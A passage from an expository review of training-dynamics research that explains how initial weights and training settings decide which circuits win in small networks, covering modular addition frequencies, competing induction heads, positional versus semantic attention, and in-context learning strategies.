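Ding and colleagues tested whether a strong initial signal causes a frequency to survive, since the correlation could also arise from some other feature of the embedding that makes a frequency both strong and likely to survive. They enlarged or shrank one frequency's signal in an initial embedding, left the other frequencies alone and trained the network. The frequency survived in nearly 100% of trials when its signal was far above the average of the others, and rarely survived when it was far below. So initial signal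 is a cause of survival, at least at the extremes.

They then built embeddings with only two strong frequencies and set the signal of every other frequency to one millionth. The stronger of the two always survived. The weaker one survived more often when they made its signal larger, but in some runs a frequency that started near zero grew back and survived.

One reason may be that circles work only in combination. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a trained network, it could no longer add. With two circles the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. In another test, they trained a network normally, noted its two strongest final circles, and restarted training from the initial embedding with every other frequency deleted. The network then solved the task with two circles. When they kept two random frequencies instead, the network ended up with at least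 three circles. The test doesn't show whether the original two frequencies did better because their initial signals were larger or because they work well together.

The outcome to explain is therefore a set of frequencies. A full map of basins could have 146,160 regions, one for each way to choose three, four or five frequencies out of 29. Ding and colleagues measured how often each frequency survives, but we can infer little from this about where the boundaries between those regions lie.

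More circles survived training with larger embeddings, and fewer survived with stronger weight decay. With no weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalize.

Ding and colleagues also looked at how fast each signal changed during the first four steps. A linear classifier that used both the initial signal and this early change separated surviving frequencies from dead ones with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, a classifier that always predicts death is right 83% to 90% of the time, so 83.8% is impressive only if the test set had a more even mix. The paper does not report the mix.

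### An equation fitted after the fact

Ding and colleagues first tried to describe the signals with equations of the Lotka-Volterra type, in which products of two signals represent interactions between circles. With 29 frequencies there are 435 such products. The equations fitted the measured rates of change almost perfectly, but when the researchers used them to compute a whole trajectory, errors piled up and the calculation became unstable. A linear equation worked better:

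x′ = Ax + b

The list x holds the 29 signals, the matrix A describes how each signal affects the growth of the others, and b is a list of constants. The fit remained good even with most entries of A forced to zero. It covers only the first 1,000 of 30,000 training steps, because after that the embedding changes almost entirely through weight decay.

The linear equation is a useful summary of a run, but it can't explain why runs diverge, because a linear system has at most one isolated resting point and so can't have two separate attractors with a boundary between them. In the toy network of two competing circuits, the product terms created the second attractor. Ding and colleagues fitted a separate matrix to each run, so the coefficients record the differences between seeds without explaining them. They read the coefficients as signs that some circles help each other and others compete, but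 they did not test any coefficient by changing one circle and measuring the other.

### A race inside each neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived their equations from the training rule. Their network is simpler, with one hidden layer:

f(x, y) = sum over neurons m of ξ_m · σ(θ_m[x] + θ_m[y])

Neuron m has an input weight θ_m[x] for each number x. It adds the weights for the two inputs, applies the function σ, and multiplies the result by a list of output weights ξ_m, one for each possible answer. The experiments use 512 neurons and p = 23, which gives 11 frequencies.

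We can write a neuron's input weights as a sum of 11 waves plus a constant, and do the same for its output weights. Each frequency in a neuron then has an input wave with magnitude α and phase φ, and an output wave with magnitude β and phase ψ. He and colleagues found that after training, each neuron has only one frequency left, with ψ = 2φ. Yip and colleagues had already found the same phase doubling in transformers. The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ measures how far a frequency is from satisfying ψ = 2φ.

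Their proof needs several simplifications:

- σ squares its input, where the experiments mostly use ReLU. Squaring a sum of two waves with phase φ produces a wave with phase 2φ, which is why the output phase has to match 2φ.
- The initial weights are tiny. The network then gives every answer almost the same probability, so the error that corrects one neuron hardly depends on what the other neurons compute.
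- Training uses all p² sums. Waves of different frequencies cancel when added up over all the numbers, so within a neuron no frequency affects the growth of another.
- The training steps are infinitely small.

Each frequency in each neuron then follows its own small set of equations:

α′ = 2pαβ · cos D

β′ = pα² · cos D

D′ = −p(4β + α²/β) · sin D

(The paper's main text prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the derivation in its appendix gives a plus.)

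If D is below 90 degrees, cos D is positive and both waves grow. Above 90 degrees they shrink at first, while D moves towards zero. D reaches zero from every starting value except exactly 180 degrees. Doubling both magnitudes quadruples the rates at which they grow, so a pair of waves that starts slightly better aligned than other pairs ends up much larger.

The table shows a numerical solution for three competing frequencies that start with equal magnitudes. It gives the growth of the output wave at two points during the competition.

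| Initial misalignment | Growth when the leader has grown 10-fold | Growth when the leader has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 60° | about 5-fold | about 9-fold |
| 120° | about 1.6-fold | about 1.9-fold |

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start with the same magnitude κ and random phases, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate, within a time of roughly log p/(pκ). In the online version of the paper, they track all 11 frequencies in one neuron. Frequency 7 starts with the smallest misalignment, and its magnitude pulls away from the others after about 1,000 steps.

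He and colleagues say in their abstract that initial magnitude and phase alignment both determine which frequency wins, but their proof covers only alignment because it assumes equal initial magnitudes. Their evidence for magnitude comes from simulations in which they varied a frequency's initial magnitude and misalignment and trained for 10,000 steps. Final magnitudes were largest where the initial magnitude was large and the misalignment was small.

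The assumption that all frequencies start with equal magnitudes matters a lot. According to the same equations, a frequency misaligned by 60 degrees overtakes a perfectly aligned one if both its magnitudes start about 8% larger. At 120 degrees, they must start about 44% larger. Ordinary random weights vary in magnitude by more than 8% from one frequency to the next, so the best-aligned frequency should often lose to a larger one in ordinary runs.

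He et al. call this process competition, but no frequency's equation contains another frequency's magnitude. The winner simply grows faster, whereas each circuit in the toy network slowed the other's growth. The frequency equations become inaccurate once the weights are large, so they don't show what finally holds the losing frequencies back.

This is still a good example of an explanation by basins, because He et al. identify which property of the initial weights matters, and saying only that the weights fix the result would explain very little. When two frequencies start with equal magnitudes, the boundary between their basins lies where their misalignments are equal, and we can predict which frequency will win in a neuron without training it.

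### Beyond the simplified neuron

With ReLU, a neuron that starts with one frequency mostly keeps it. He and colleagues calculated that weaker waves also appear at multiples of that frequency, with about 1/9 of its strength at three times the frequency and 1/25 at five times. When they trained networks on 75% of the sums, the cancellation between frequencies was no longer exact, and traces of the losing frequencies remained in each neuron until weight decay removed them.

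*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) supports this account, also deriving frequencies that evolve almost independently, but starting from the statistics of the training data. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) limits the account by showing that a network with just one neuron need not settle on a single frequency. Training on modular addition is therefore not enough to produce the pattern, and the conditions in the proof by He and colleagues matter.

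Changing the seed changes which frequency wins each neuron, but the network as a whole still ends up with all 11. By symmetry, each frequency has the same chance of winning a given neuron. With 512 neurons, each frequency wins 46 or 47 on average. The chance that any frequency wins none is negligible, and He and colleagues found all 11 in the trained network. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same even spread for a network of 1,024 neurons trained on a more general kind of modular addition.

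In the networks of Ding and colleagues, by contrast, most frequencies disappeared from the whole network. Two differences in the setup probably contribute. All the neurons in these networks take their input from one shared embedding, so a frequency that fades there fades for every neuron at once. Ding and colleagues also used weight decay, which He and colleagues left out of their main experiments. No one has yet changed these features one at a time to see when competition between frequencies within neurons leads to the loss of whole frequencies.

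### Three ways to build an induction head

An induction head continues a text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came next. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the circuit predicts "Lovelace". The circuit needs two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. A head in an earlier layer copies information from one position back, so the position of "Lovelace" holds a record that "Ada" came before it. A head in a later layer then finds a position whose record matches the current word, and the network outputs the word at that position.

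In a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, any two layers can do this. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, mapped which of the three possible circuits wins from different initial weights. They describe each circuit by three strengths:

| Circuit | Look one position back | Find the match | Output the word |
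|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | α | β | γ |
| Layers 1 and 3 | α | β′ | γ′ |
| Layers 2 and 3 | α′ | β″ | γ′ |

(These letters have nothing to do with the magnitudes in modular addition, and here the dashes only tell strengths apart.)

For each run, Musat and colleagues drew the initial values of β and β″ at random between 0 and 0.6 and set the other five strengths to zero. Each training text held four pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one of those pairs, and the network had to supply the second. The tokens' embeddings changed from text to text, so the network couldn't memorize the pairs. After training, the researchers tested each circuit alone by deleting the others, and counted the one with the lowest loss as the winner. They repeated this for several thousand seeds and coloured each starting point by its winner.

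The result is close to a picture of basins of attraction, and it rules out the simplest prediction, that a circuit wins if its own strengths start large. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 fits that prediction, since it tends to win when β″ is large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 wins in part of the map even though all three of its strengths start at zero. It seems to benefit from a large β, which belongs to the circuit in layers 1 and 2. That circuit seems to need both β and β″ to be large, although β″ belongs to the circuit in layers 2 and 3.

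Musat and colleagues explain this by cooperation and competition between circuits. The two circuits that start in layer 1 share α and do their matching in different layers, so both can grow together. A large β may help the circuit in layers 1 and 3 by encouraging α to grow. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 conflicts with both of the others. It uses layer 2 to look back, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 uses that layer to search. It also uses layer 3 to search a different set of records from the circuit in layers 1 and 3. These last two circuits compete even though they share γ′, so sharing a part isn't enough for cooperation. A large β″ could then help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by strengthening the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3.

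The boundaries fit this account. They are sharp between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and each of its competitors, and blurred between the two circuits that cooperate. But a blurred boundary could also mean that some networks contain a mixture of the two cooperating circuits, which the test would not detect because it allows only one winner per network.

There is strong evidence that β and β″ affect the outcome, because the researchers set both values themselves. The account of which circuits help or hinder each other's growth is an interpretation, which Musat and colleagues support with growth curves from 12 runs. A stronger test would hold β″ at zero throughout training, or block the circuit in layers 2 and 3 partway through, and check whether the circuit in layers 1 and 3 recovers.

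They do prove one kind of competition, in a two-layer network where an induction head competes with memorized pairs. Memorization removes the error on the examples it can answer, so the induction head learns only from the remaining ones. If r is the share of examples with rare tokens, which the network can't memorize, and v is the share of the others whose usual partner has changed, then memorization multiplies the gradient for the induction head by about

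r + (1 − r)v

With r = 0.2 and v = 0.1, this is 0.28, so the induction head receives about a quarter of the gradient it would get without memorization. The −2b term in the toy network represents the same effect.

### How much of training the map covers

The map is readable because Musat and colleagues reduced training to very few dimensions. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data and architecture, weights that start in a particular low-dimensional space stay there when training follows the average gradient. They do not prove that training pulls weights that start elsewhere into that space, but their experiments suggest it does.

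The space has 28 dimensions for a two-layer network with one head per layer, and 100 for three layers. To make the map, Musat and colleagues kept only the seven strengths in the table, reset everything else after each training step, and varied the starting values of only two. The smooth regions are therefore a two-dimensional slice of a much larger space. They could look more complicated in unrestricted training, since Kwok and colleagues found training sensitive to small early changes.

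Some evidence suggests that the restriction leaves the main dynamics intact. In the two-layer network, confining training to four directions gave results close to those of unrestricted training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tracked 19 such directions. Confining training to the three that form the induction head made the circuit appear slightly sooner but otherwise changed little. Neither comparison tests the basin boundaries, because the network did not have several induction heads to choose between.

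The runs on the map also stopped as soon as the loss fell below 0.5, so the circuit ahead at that moment counts as the winner, whether or not it would have stayed ahead. In larger models, the early induction heads often don't last. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared the induction heads present when the circuit first appears with those at the end of training in three language models of about a billion parameters, and found an overlap of about a third in each. In one of them, OLMoE, the two most selective early heads had lost nearly all their selectivity by the end.

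## Positional or semantic attention as a phase transition derived from equations

The maps so far came from training networks and examining the results, and Zhong and colleagues fitted their border to finished runs. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) calculates a border from equations for a much simpler network.

Their two solutions differ in whether attention mixes tokens based on their positions in the text (positional attention) or on what the tokens are (semantic attention). Cui and colleagues first show that a small transformer can use either to solve a counting task. For each letter in a sequence of 15, the network has to output how often that letter occurs. In a shorter example, A, D, D, C becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. They got each solution by fixing some weights at zero throughout training, so that attention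 could use only positions or only letters. Both networks scored above 99.8% on new sequences.

When Cui and colleagues unfroze the weights, changed them slightly and trained for another 100 passes over the data, the weights hardly moved and each network kept its positional or semantic attention. So training can stay at either solution once it is there, but we can't tell from this which one an ordinary run would reach.

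### A teacher and a student

To calculate that two solutions exist, and which has the lower loss, Cui and colleagues needed a simpler task. A fixed network called the teacher produces the correct answers, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce them. Each input sentence has two tokens, and each token is a list of d random numbers. The teacher replaces each token with a weighted average of the two, using the weights

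T = (1 − ω) · softmax(h hᵀ) + ω · A

Here h holds one number per token, which the teacher computes from the token's entries using its own list of d weights, Q*. The score between two tokens is the product of their numbers, and softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. This part is semantic because the weights depend on the tokens' entries. The table A is positional because it always gives a token 0.6 of its own value and 0.4 of the other's. The mixture parameter ω runs from 0 (all semantic) to 1 (all positional).

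| Numbers h for the two tokens | Token's weight on itself, ω = 0 | ω = 0.3 | ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The student is a single attention layer. An ordinary attention layer computes its scores with two large matrices, one for queries and one for keys. In the student these are tied, so one matrix serves as both. This matrix has low rank, and here it is just a list of d weights, Q. Before computing scores, the student adds a fixed position vector p to the first token and −p to the second. Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

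If Q lines up with Q*, the student's numbers follow the teacher's h, and its attention is semantic. If Q lines up with p, the first token's number shifts up and the second's shifts down by the same amount. On their own, shifts of 0.45 and −0.45 would give each token a weight of 0.6 on itself, as in A. But the student can't be purely positional, because its numbers also depend partly on the tokens' content through Q.

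### Reducing the student to a few numbers

Cui and colleagues let the number of training sentences n and the dimension d grow to infinity together while keeping the ratio α = n/d fixed. (This α is unrelated to the attention rate in the Clock and Pizza experiments.) With d = 1,000, for example, α = 1.5 means 1,500 sentences.

In this limit a few summary statistics can replace the student's d weights. The main ones are the overlap m between Q and the position vector, the overlap θ between Q and the teacher's weights, and the size of Q. They are enough because each number the student computes is a sum of many small random contributions. Across many sentences these sums follow a bell curve, and their mean, spread and correlation with the teacher's numbers depend on Q only through the summary statistics.

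The statistics describe the trained student, which we don't know in advance, so Cui and colleagues find them with self-consistent equations. One group starts from a guess at the statistics and computes how strongly the training data would push the weights in each direction. The other group computes the statistics of a student in which this push balances the penalty on large weights. If these statistics match the guess, the guess is a solution. Otherwise, they become the next guess.

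Such equations can have several solutions. A one-variable example is x = tanh(2x), which appears in the physics of magnets. If we start from 0.1 and repeatedly apply the right-hand side, we end at about 0.96, but if we start from −0.1 we end at about −0.96.

Each solution for the student corresponds to a point where the gradient of the training loss is zero. Cui and colleagues found two important solutions, both minima. At the positional minimum, m is above zero and θ is zero, while at the semantic minimum, m is zero and θ is above zero. They found no solution with a lower training loss, though that doesn't prove there is none. Their derivation also assumes that an iterative algorithm converges. They think this can be proved, but that it would take considerable work.

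### Where the border lies

The equations also give the training loss at each minimum. For a sizeable range of ω, the two losses are equal at a threshold α_c, below which the positional minimum has the lower loss and above which the semantic one does. As ω rises, the semantic part of the teacher becomes harder to detect and α_c grows, so more positional tasks need more data before the semantic minimum has the lower loss.

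Cui and colleagues compared their calculations with simulations at d = 1,000. They ran gradient descent for 5,000 passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.15, and averaged each point over 24 random versions of the problem. At ω = 0.3, the simulated losses, overlaps and test errors were all close to the calculated values. The calculated border also followed the simulated one across a map of ω and α. In a separate check at α = 1.5, they varied d from 10 to 500, with 30 runs at each size. As d grew, the overlaps clustered more tightly around two values, one for each minimum.

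The position of the border depends on the set-up. A student with separate queries and keys needed more data before the semantic minimum had the lower loss. Changing the table A also moved the border, but there were still two regions.

The student's positional solution is not very good. Cui and colleagues also trained a simple linear layer that mixes tokens by position only. At ω = 0.3, this layer had a lower test error than the attention layer everywhere below α_c, probably because it doesn't pick up the content that leaks into the student's scores. The attention layer does better only past a second threshold, which was at or above α_c in every setting they tried.

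The transition at α_c is sharp because the positional and semantic minima switch which has the lower loss, so the overlaps of the lowest-loss solution jump. Both minima exist just below and just above α_c, and their losses change gradually. In a finite network, the losses also depend on which sentences are in the training set. Close to α_c, the positional minimum should have the lower loss for some training sets and the semantic minimum for others. These chance differences shrink as n and d grow, and α alone determines which loss is lower only in the infinite limit.

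### The solution with the lowest loss and the solution training reaches

The phase diagram by Cui and colleagues shows which minimum has the lower loss. Training may not end up there, just as water can stay liquid below its freezing point even though ice is then the more stable state. The map of Clocks and Pizzas, by contrast, records what training reached.

For the toy network of two competing circuits, a map of lowest-loss solutions would have a single border at r/s = 1, even though some runs with r/s just above 1 still end in the second circuit.

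This difference is especially important because of where Cui and colleagues started their simulations. They started the student at the position vector to reach the positional minimum and at the teacher's weights, Q*, to reach the semantic one. Starting there is a good way to check that each minimum exists and has the calculated loss, but nobody training a real network could start at Q*, because that requires already knowing the answer. A random list of 1,000 weights typically has an overlap of about 0.03 with any given direction, where 1 is perfect alignment, so an ordinary run starts close to neither minimum.

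In an appendix, Cui and colleagues also tried random starts, at α = 2 and with a different optimizer, Adam. With d = 100, the runs could end in either minimum. With larger d, they reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and a considerable number reached neither. The theory doesn't predict how often each outcome occurs, because it describes the loss landscape and not the path that training takes through it.

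### Adding the dynamics

In *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) calculated where training leads from a random start on nearly the same task. Their student is trained on a new sentence at every step, so data is unlimited and there is no α. They also hold the overall size of the student's weights fixed, which leaves two overlaps to track, one positional and one semantic.

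At the start both overlaps are close to zero and the loss surface is almost flat. While they remain small, each grows in proportion to its current size:

m′ = k_pos · m

θ′ = k_sem · θ

The rates depend on how steeply the loss curves downwards in each direction. For a large network, the faster-growing overlap almost always becomes large first, because both have to grow by a factor of about √d before training leaves the flat region. So the outcome depends on the shape of the loss near the starting point, and the depth of the two minima doesn't matter at this stage.

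Arnaboldi and colleagues then drew a phase diagram that shows which minima exist and which one training reaches. Its axes are ω and a, the strength of the teacher's positional part. At a = 1, the two growth rates are equal at ω ≈ 0.64. Below that value large networks reach the semantic minimum, and above it they reach the positional one. If we apply the paper's loss formula to a fully semantic and a fully positional student, their losses are equal at roughly ω = 0.75. Between 0.64 and 0.75, training therefore tends to reach the positional minimum even though the semantic one has the lower loss.

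Their simulations at ω = 0.67 show this happening. Most runs with d = 1,000 ended at the positional minimum, but some reached the semantic one. (The caption to this plot calls the first group's minimum semantic, which must be a slip, because the same caption gives the semantic minimum as the one with the lowest loss.)

Arnaboldi and colleagues ran 64 simulations for each value of ω, with different initial weights and data, to see how much chance matters near the border. The share that reached the semantic minimum fell gradually around ω = 0.64, and even more gradually at d = 100. They expect the share to drop in a single step only when d is infinite.

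A rough calculation shows that the influence of the starting weights fades slowly as d increases. Suppose two overlaps grow exponentially until one reaches full size, and one grows 20% more slowly than the other. The slower one can still reach full size first if it starts far enough ahead, which would happen in about 32% of runs at d = 100, 25% at d = 1,000 and 11% at d = 1,000,000. The recipe sets the growth rates and the seed sets the head start. Together they give a distribution of outcomes that could not be derived from the depths of the minima alone.

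In another region of the phase diagram, the only minimum is semantic, but training first moves towards positional attention. It slows down in a nearly flat part of the loss landscape where attention is positional, and only later moves towards the semantic minimum.

Whether the border is sharp also depends on how the teacher combines its two parts. Arnaboldi and colleagues describe an alternative teacher that includes position in the scores before softmax, instead of mixing in a fixed table afterwards. As that teacher becomes more positional, the lowest-loss solution changes smoothly from semantic to positional, with no phase transition. A task can therefore have both positional and semantic content without having two separate solutions.

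Training can also reach the solution with the lowest loss. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) calculated when an attention layer learns to copy the previous token, which is the first step of an induction head. Their theory finds the attention pattern that the data and a built-in preference for small weights jointly favour. They treat whether an optimizer reaches that pattern as a separate question. At about 300 training sequences, the favoured pattern jumps from attending to all tokens equally to copying. Two minima coexist around the jump, as in the model by Cui and colleagues, but every run with softmax attention reached the favoured one.

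Lavie and colleagues also tested linear attention, which leaves out softmax, and found that the change to copying was gradual. Because training could get stuck in a worse minimum, they trained several networks for each amount of data and reported only the runs that reached the best minimum. This is a fair test of a theory about the best solution, but the close match in their plots doesn't show how often an ordinary run would find that solution.

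## How data diversity and training time select an in-context learning algorithm

Cui and colleagues calculated which solution has the lower loss for a given amount of data, but not how training reaches that solution. Phase diagrams from research on in-context learning show part of this process, because training time is one of their axes.

In-context learning is a trained network's ability to pick up a pattern from its input and use it without any change to its weights. A language model that reads three English words with their French translations can often translate a fourth. It might recognize the task from its training, or it might work out the rule from the examples. Only the second method works on a task that wasn't in its training.

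### Four ways to continue a sequence

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to predict each next state in sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the chance of moving to each state depends only on the present state. Before training, they drew N random chains with ten states each, where N ranged from 4 to 2,048. Each training sequence contained 512 states from one of these chains, with no label identifying the chain.

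The paper describes four algorithms for this task. The two retrieval algorithms compare the context with the N training chains and average their predictions, giving better matches more weight. The two inference algorithms predict only from counts in the context. Each kind has one version that uses the frequencies of single states and one that uses the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring states.

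Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two training chains. One chain switches states 60% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The context is ABABABABA, from a new chain that always switches.

| Algorithm | What it does with this context | Chance that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state retrieval | averages the two chains, since both produce A and B equally often | 35% |
| Pair retrieval | picks the first chain, because eight switches in a row are very unlikely under the second | 60% |
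| Single-state inference | counts four Bs among nine letters | 44% |
| Pair inference | counts four As followed by B and none followed by A, then adds one to each count | 83% |

Pair inference comes closest to the true answer of 100%. If the context had come from the first training chain, pair retrieval would have been exactly right. In general, pair retrieval has the lowest loss on the training chains, and pair inference predicts new chains best.

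### Drawing the map

To find out which algorithm a network was using, Park and colleagues ran two tests. In the first they shuffled the context, which leaves the frequency of each state unchanged but scrambles the pairs. They measured the network's error with the KL divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

pair use = (error after shuffling − error before) / (error from knowing only the state frequencies)

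The second test asks whether the network's predictions lean towards the training chains. They took a context from a new chain, worked out the transition probabilities that the network's predictions implied, and compared these with the N training chains and with N freshly drawn ones:

closeness to retrieval = 1 − (distance to nearest training chain) / (distance to nearest fresh chain)

A network with no preference for its training chains scores about 0, and one that reproduces a training chain exactly scores 1. Together, the two scores divide the map into four phases, one for each algorithm. As a check, Park and colleagues compared the networks' predictions directly with those of the four algorithms and found the same phases.

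Early in training, the networks use single-state algorithms. If the number of training chains, N, is large enough, pair inference appears suddenly after about 600 steps, when an induction head forms, and the timing hardly depends on N. At step 839, the error on new chains drops abruptly as N reaches 64, and above that value the networks do almost as well on new chains as on familiar ones. With 4 chains, a network later settles into pair retrieval. With roughly 32 to 1,024, networks learn pair inference and then drift into pair retrieval. With 2,048, a network is still using pair inference when training ends at about 108,000 steps.

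Making the network four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for pair inference from 64 to 1,024. Park and colleagues think a larger network has more room to store training chains, so the retrieval algorithms appear sooner. But they gave every network the same total computation, so the wider ones trained for fewer steps. When they compared networks after 10,000 steps each, the larger ones looked better at generalizing. The apparent effect of width can therefore reverse depending on whether total computation or the number of steps is held fixed.

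Changes to the MLP alone are easier to interpret. When its hidden layer was a sixteenth of the usual size, pair inference appeared with only 32 chains. When the layer was four times the usual size, the network trained on 64 chains never showed pair inference. Both results fit the idea that MLPs store the chains. Changing how positions were encoded, with the same task, also raised the number of chains needed for pair inference from 64 to 256.

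Park and colleagues don't state how many training seeds they used. They repeated each measurement on 30 different test chains, which doesn't show how much the borders would move if someone retrained the networks.

### Why the skill fades

Near the borders, one algorithm may not describe a network well. Park and colleagues therefore approximated each network's predicted probabilities by a weighted mix of the four algorithms:

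p(next) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. In the example with A and B, a network that put half its weight on each pair algorithm would give B about a 72% chance.

The mix fits closely almost everywhere, with small deviations at the phase borders. To test whether four weights were flexible enough to fit anything, Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with four arbitrary predictors. The weights on these predictors stayed roughly constant during training and showed no phases. When they fitted all eight predictors together, the arbitrary ones received almost no weight.

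At N = 64, most of the weight moves from single-state inference to pair inference. After about 1,000 steps, it starts to move slowly to pair retrieval. The training loss falls throughout because each change improves predictions on the training chains. The error on new chains falls as the weight moves to pair inference and rises again as it moves to pair retrieval, a pattern researchers call transience.

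Park and colleagues fitted the weights using only training chains, and the same weights predicted the rise and fall on new chains. This is a stronger result than a close fit to the training chains. The networks always did slightly better on new chains than the mix predicted, possibly because some circuit turns on retrieval mainly for familiar sequences.

In one demonstration, a network received the repeating pattern 0, 1, 2. During the pair-inference phase, it continued the pattern perfectly. After it switched to pair retrieval, its accuracy fell to one third because it followed the most similar training chain instead.

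### A race between circuits

A mix of outputs doesn't prove that the network contains separate circuits. Park and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence of them. They could partly reconstruct training chains from MLP neurons in the retrieval phases, and attention patterns changed when the weights did. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits on the same kind of task by cutting connections one at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed.

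Gibson and colleagues found that pair inference relies on an induction head. Pair retrieval uses a different circuit, which turns each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers, averages these lists over the whole context, and uses the average to look up a stored chain. When they replaced this average with one from another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to the other chain, which shows that the average carries the chain's identity.

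They also studied what sets the lower threshold, which was about 94 chains in their networks. Below it, a network goes from single-state inference to single-state retrieval and then gradually to pair retrieval, without passing through pair inference. They explain the threshold as a race, in which the network's output is approximately

p = ϑ·p_a + (1 − ϑ)·p_b

Here p_a and p_b are the predictions of two circuits, and ϑ is the share the network gives to the first. Training raises ϑ when the first circuit gives the correct next state a higher probability than the second does. ϑ also multiplies the first circuit's gradient, so a circuit that falls behind learns more slowly. An early lead can therefore decide which circuit develops, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

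Gibson and colleagues tested the race explanation by changing how fast each competitor learns. When they slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of the chain each sequence came from, the threshold rose about tenfold. Each test used four seeds, but the shifts are large and in the predicted direction. Slowing the induction head is especially good evidence for a race because it left the architecture and the data unchanged.

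Gibson and colleagues used more seeds to study the threshold itself. Among 64 seeds trained with 94 chains, some runs soon formed an induction head and others had not done so after 50,000 steps, with few in between. In another experiment, with 16 seeds, the outcome changed abruptly for each seed as the number of chains varied, but the number at which it changed differed between seeds. They shifted the curves to line up these jumps before plotting them together. A map that averaged over seeds would have a more gradual border than a map for a single seed.

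### Strategy coopetition

Competing circuits can also help each other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on drawings of handwritten characters. Each input contains two labelled characters followed by a query from the same class as one of them, and the network has to give the query's label. Each of the 12,800 classes has 20 drawings and keeps the same label throughout training.

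The network first learns to find the matching character in the context and copy its label, a strategy Singh and colleagues call in-context learning. It later switches to what they call context-constrained in-weights learning, in which it has memorized each class's label but looks for that label only among the two in the context.

Swapping the two labels in the context distinguished the two strategies. A network that copies from the matching character gives the swapped label, whereas one that relies on memory gives the original. The strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted from copying to memory.

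Almost all of this change takes place in the first layer. During in-context learning, first-layer heads store information about each character at the position of its label. Later they attend to the label itself. Under both strategies, the second layer finds the right label and copies it to the output. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into networks from earlier in the run, those networks behaved much as before, except for ones from the very start. In the networks that Gibson and colleagues studied, the second layer changes, while the first layer looks one state back for both pair algorithms.

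In-context learning may appear at all because it shares a layer with the strategy that eventually replaces it. Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that memorizing them was useless and only in-context learning could work. The network then learned much more slowly, but it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer from the end of an ordinary run.

That second layer had already been through a period of in-context learning, which could have prepared it for the test. So Singh and colleagues repeated the test with second layers from a run in which only the memorizing strategy could work. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences helped, while earlier and later ones did not. A half-developed memorizing strategy therefore supplies a part that in-context learning needs. But when they moved a network with a fully developed memorizing strategy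 to ordinary data, the strategy blocked in-context learning, which never appeared. They call this combination of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

They reproduce it with a small mathematical model in which gradient descent adjusts four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, to reduce the loss

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + λ‖a⊗d‖²

The stars mark the correct values. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the next, so a circuit works only when all its lists are correct. In-context learning needs a, b and c, while the memorizing strategy needs d, b and c. The shared lists, b and c, represent the second layer. The last term penalizes having a and d at the same time, because they represent competing uses of the first-layer heads. Since d has 160 entries and the other lists have 20 each, d takes longer to learn.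 The number μ puts in-context learning at a disadvantage by keeping the first bracket above zero even when a, b and c are correct.

Singh and colleagues simulated the model with 12 seeds. With μ = 0.1, *a* typically grew first, then slowly shrank to zero as *d* replaced it, though some runs never left the initial plateau. With μ = 0, in-context learning became dominant and remained so.

The value of μ determines whether training stays at the in-context solution, where a, b and c are correct and d is zero. If μ = 0, the loss there is zero and cannot fall further, so the solution is an attractor. If μ is positive, the loss is above zero and the gradient pushes d towards its correct value, so training stays there only temporarily.

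Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning has a similar disadvantage in the transformer. The matching character in the context is usually a different drawing from the query, so finding it may be harder than recalling a fixed label. So they made the two drawings identical, and in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer, but that is weaker evidence because in-context learning fades slowly in large networks even on ordinary data.

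They report only "a few seeds" for the main experiment. Changing the data seed made almost no difference, while changing the initial weights shifted the timing of the strategies but not their order. To check whether in-context learning came from lucky initial weights, they identified the three first-layer heads that supported it in the main run, then retrained from the same starting point with those heads disabled. In-context learning still appeared, slightly later.

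### Fit against complexity

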